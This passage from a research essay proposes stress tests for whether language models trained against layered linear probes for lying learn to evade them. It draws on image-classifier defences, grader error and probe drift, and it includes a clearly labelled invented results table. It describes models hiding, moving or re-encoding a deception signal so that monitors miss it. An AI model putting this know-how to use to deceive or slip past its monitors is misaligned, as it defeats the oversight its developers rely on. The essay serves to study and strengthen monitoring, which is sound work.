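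The effect of model size is also uncertain. The tests of layers and ensembles used language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies deploy. Larger models have longer activation vectors and more spare neurons, which should make hiding easier, and the SQL penalty might shrink in a model that finds SQL easy. But larger models also have more layers where a signal must be hidden, and companies would use them for harder tasks, where a small disturbance could again hurt performance. Gupta and Jenner found little difference between models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show which effect is stronger, and they did not vary the number of layers probed.

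## Which stress tests would show whether the cost rises or the signal moves?

If a model fails to evade a monitor in an experiment, either the monitor is hard to evade or the test was too weak. Researchers met this problem earlier in image classification, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a dog for a car. Some tried to prevent such mistakes by combining several detectors or layers.

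### Ensembles in image classifiers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three defences that each combined weaker ones, and all failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. One defence ran three separately designed detectors and raised an alarm if any fired. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of 0.11 to the image. Fooling the classifier and evading all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small to see.

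Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed something closer to a multi-layer ensemble, which combines the predictions of linear classifiers fitted at intermediate layers of an image network. They had found that an image altered to fool the layers at one depth, whether early, middle or late, did not fool those at the other depths. They reported about 72% accuracy on altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 48% on those from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

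In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the defence from its published code, repeated the original kind of test and then ran stronger ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unaltered images | Altered images, original kind of test | Altered images, stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 48% | 14% |

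The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72% because the larger models behind the best published results were unavailable. The layers made different errors on images altered to fool a single layer, but this gave little protection against attacks aimed at the whole defence. Similarly, probes that miss different lies before training could miss the same ones afterwards.

A defence can look strong because the test missed its weakness, so the test needs checking too. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) planted a weakness in each defended classifier, modifying it so that every image was guaranteed to have a successful alteration. They then ran the defence's original evaluation on the modified classifier. For 11 of 13 published defences, the evaluation failed this check. The layer ensemble's original evaluation found the planted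 weakness only 60% of the time.

Errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in the first version of the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, which had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

### Equal conditions for every ensemble

A stress test could compare probe ensembles covering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers of a 32-layer model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each ensemble should have the same false alarm budget, for example 1% of harmless responses. The budget should apply to the combined verdict, because its false alarm rate can differ from an estimate based on the separate parts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) estimated a seven-part safeguard's false refusal rate at 60% from its separate parts, but the assembled system's measured rate was 83%.

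Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. With 1,000 harmless responses, the threshold depends on about ten of them, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 responses, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%.

Auditors should report recall at the old threshold and at a new one set on the trained model's harmless responses. The two figures can support different conclusions, because a probe's accuracy and its false positive rate can change separately. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B became a chat model, the false positive rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two. An earlier study of the same change found lower probe accuracy at most layers.

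The ensembles should also cover the same range of depths, which the monitors in the SQL experiment did not. A four-probe ensemble could use layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, or layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Testing both would show how much placement matters. The single probe should use the best layer.

Training effort has to be equal too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that uneven computing budgets bias comparisons between robustness tests. Even an equal budget may be too small for the larger ensembles, which auditors can check by plotting recall against training steps. If the 32-layer ensemble's recall is still falling when training stops, the result applies only to that budget. Auditors should also first test every set-up against a monitor that models are known to evade, such as a single frozen probe. If a set-up fails against that monitor, its failure against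 the 32-layer ensemble is not evidence that the ensemble is robust.

Training runs vary, so each probe ensemble needs several runs with different random seeds. The evasion cost is the smallest loss of capability with which a model can evade the monitor, so averaging the runs would overstate it. If five models trained to evade probes on 16 layers all succeed and lose 12, 14, 11, 3 and 13 points of capability, the cost is at most 3 points. Auditors should pick the best run on one set of tasks and measure its loss on another, because the best of five noisy results partly reflects luck.

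With six ensembles, five seeds and three model sizes, the test needs 90 training runs before any controls. Thirty-two probes cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B but only 40% of the layers in Llama-3.3-70B, so auditors should report the spacing of the probes as well as their number.

### Looking for the signal after training

The first control is a model with the same fine-tuning but no probes in its training, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes at six layers of two models, froze the probes and applied them after routine updates that did not train the models against them. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, did so in only about 2%. Refitting the probes recovered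 most of the loss.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe requests. A control that uses a different kind of probe could therefore be misleading. Duan used five seeds to vary the data for fitting the probes, but this does not replace repeating the model's training.

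Drift can be more complicated than a rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Correcting for rotation alone reversed about half of the drift, and reversing all of it required a more general linear transformation. A refit probe can adapt to either kind of change.

If an ensemble covers fewer than all 32 layers, auditors can also fit probes at the remaining layers, which play no part in training. If these held-out probes still detect the lies after a refit, the model has hidden the signal only at the layers the ensemble covers. If the ensemble covers all 32 layers, the held-out probes have to differ in another way, for example by being trained on other kinds of lies.

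The next probe to test is a small neural network trained on the same activations. It can find a signal that linear probes miss, but its flexibility means it may also learn a shortcut. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on made-up ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to AUROC and shuffles labels only among examples that share a suspected shortcut.

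In a lie-detection test, a neural network might use the topic as a shortcut. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.85 with real labels and 0.75 when auditors shuffle the labels within each topic, its selectivity is only 0.10, and most of its success comes from lies being more common in some topics than in others.

A non-linear probe can also fail because it is badly trained. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a non-linear probe scored higher than a linear one in one comparison (0.852 to 0.804) but lower in another (0.525 to 0.560). Before concluding that a signal is gone, auditors should plant a known signal like the four-point example, where only the product of two entries reveals a lie, and confirm that the probe finds it.

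A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Auditors can test for this by erasing what the probe found and measuring whether the model still lies. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) compares this kind of erasure with removing the same number of random directions. One random draw is not enough, since *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied widely between draws. The erasure method matters too. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, but this never happened with LEACE or a projection that equalises the class means.

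Auditors can also use random directions as a control for lost capability, by replacing the probes' weight vectors with random ones and repeating the training. If capability falls as much as it did with the real probes, the drop comes mostly from constraining so many layers rather than from hiding deception.

### Checking the behaviour and the capability

The behaviour needs a separate test, because the model might have stopped lying or come to believe what it says. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the conversation clearly supports it, the model asserts it once the pressure to lie is removed, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The second kind suits a stress test best, because auditors can repeat it after training. If the model then gives the false answer without pressure, that answer no longer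 counts as a lie.

Language models that grade the responses make mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a grader given the same prompt twice changed its verdict in 4.7% of pairs. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting refusals as harmless would have made the safeguards look better than they were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Adding more graders therefore helps less than it seems to, and people should check a sample of the verdicts.

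Capability tests should include tasks that require the monitored concept, unlike the general benchmarks in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For example, keeping a false story consistent over ten questions would test whether evasion makes a model worse at lying. Explaining why a character in a novel lied would test whether evasion also damages an ability that honest users need.

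### How to read the results

The table assumes that the monitor's recall fell during training, except in the last row.

| Result after training | Reading |
|---|---|
| The model fine-tuned without probes shows the same fall | Ordinary drift |
| Frozen probes fail at the old threshold but work at a new one | The scores shifted together |
| Frozen probes fail at any useful threshold, and refit probes at the same layers succeed | The signal moved to a new direction |
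| Refit probes fail at the monitored layers but succeed at held-out layers | The model hid the signal only where the ensemble reads |
| All linear probes fail, and a non-linear reader succeeds | The model re-encoded the signal |
| Every reader fails, but the behaviour persists | The signal is gone or too well hidden for these readers |
| The behaviour is gone | Training worked, whatever the probes report |
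| The monitor still catches the behaviour | The monitor is hard to evade, or the test was too weak |

The sixth row is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. If the lie exists only as a mismatch between the truth and the planned answer, auditors could try using a separate probe for each and comparing the results.

None of these readings settles whether evasion became more expensive, because a signal can move at no cost or at a high one.

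### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. A 32-layer model lies in 90% of test conversations, and auditors train copies of it against probe ensembles of different sizes. Each row gives the best of five runs. The middle columns give recall at 1% false positives, with thresholds reset after training. The last column gives the share of false stories that the model keeps consistent. The first two rows use the four-layer ensemble.

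| Training | Conversations with a lie | Frozen probes | Refit probes | Refit probes, held-out layers | Non-linear reader | Consistent false stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 82% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning without probes | 90% | 66% | 78% | 77% | 81% | 70% |
| Against 1 layer | 89% | 6% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 70% |
| Against 4 layers | 90% | 7% | 9% | 74% | 79% | 69% |
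| Against 16 layers | 88% | 8% | 8% | 9% | 75% | 58% |
| Against 32 layers | 4% | 10% | 72% | No layers left | 76% | Too few lies to measure |

Fine-tuning without probes lowers the frozen ensemble's recall by 14 points, so ordinary drift explains only a small part of the later drops in recall. When the model is trained against a probe on one layer, the frozen probe fails but a refit probe works, which means the signal moved to a new direction. A shift in all the scores can't explain the frozen probe's failure, because the auditors reset the threshold.

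When the model is trained against probes at four layers, refit probes fail at those layers but still catch 74% of lies at the others, so probing more layers would help. When it is trained against probes at 16 layers, linear probes fail at every layer but a non-linear probe catches 75% of lies, so the model has re-encoded the signal. The model also becomes 12 points worse at keeping a story consistent. If training against random directions at 16 layers lowers consistency by 2 points, about 10 of the 12 points come from hiding deception.

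With probes on 32 layers, the model mostly stopped lying, so this run can't be plotted on the cost curve. The run was only a partial success, because the model would still lie in 40 of 1,000 conversations, and the frozen ensemble would miss 36 of those.

How many points the model loses by evading the probes depends on whether the developer refits them. With frozen probes, the model loses 0, 1 and 12 points when it evades probes on 1, 4 and 16 layers, respectively. Refit probes still have 77% recall on the one-layer run, so that run did not evade the monitor. Either way, the measured loss grows between 4 and 16 layers, and the signal also changes form.

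### Do the layers fail together?

To see whether layers fail together, auditors can record which lies each probe misses. If two probes miss shares p1 and p2 of the lies, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Two probes that each miss half of the lies both miss 25% if ρ = 0, and 45% if ρ = 0.8.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, turns the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

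n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. If six probes each miss half of the lies and all six miss the same 30%, then n = ln 0.3 / ln 0.5, or about 1.7. The six probes do the work of fewer than two independent ones. Unequal probes need some care. If one misses 10% and another 50%, n is at least 1.5 even when every lie that gets past the better probe also gets past the other.

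Yang applied this to safeguards that check an AI agent's actions. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, which made them equivalent to about 1.3 layers of safeguards. A judge combined with a list of text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, equivalent to about 2.1 layers.

A safeguard's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to what it added to other safeguards. An extra set of rules cut the rule list's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, caught nine that those groups had missed. When choosing layers, developers should therefore count the lies that each new probe catches and the others miss.

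Some lies are hard for every probe to detect, which is enough to make the probes' misses coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack on an undefended model several times, and the average correlation between two runs' successes was 0.62. No pair of their safeguards, which included linear probes at two depths, had a correlation clearly above that. Accounting for how easily each harmful request succeeded removed 71% of the correlation among the safeguards, excluding a guard model that blocked almost everything.

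Probes need a similar baseline, which auditors could get by fitting two probes at the same layer to different halves of the data and measuring how strongly their misses correlate. If the correlation is 0.9 for that pair but 0.6 for probes at layers 10 and 20, the second layer adds something that refitting does not. If it is 0.9 for both pairs, the second layer probably adds little.

Auditors should repeat the measurement after training, because the first measurement doesn't show how the ensemble performs against a model that has adapted to it. For example, six probes might each miss 20% of lies before training, with 1% of lies getting past all six. About 2.9 independent probes with the same miss rate would do as well, so n is about 2.9. If each probe misses 90% of lies after training, and 85% of lies get past all six, n falls to about 1.5.

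### Worst cases and frequencies

Yang's figures describe ordinary collections of dangerous actions, with nobody adapting to the safeguards, and Yang warns that they are not worst cases. Deliberately training a model to evade a monitor has the opposite limitation, because researchers reward evasion and keep the runs that achieve it. Success in nine of ten such runs would not mean that ordinary training has a 90% chance of producing evasion. Even as a worst case, the result covers only the methods the researchers tried.

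To estimate how often models learn to evade probes without being rewarded for it, researchers would have to train models as a developer normally would, with the probes in their intended role, and count how many end up evading them. This takes many runs if evasion is rare. If none of 20 runs produces evasion, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 runs with no evasion. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has to plan for deliberate evasion, so it needs to know the worst case. A company worried that its own training might teach evasion by accident also needs to know the frequency, which may differ between training methods, as it did between GRPO and DPO.
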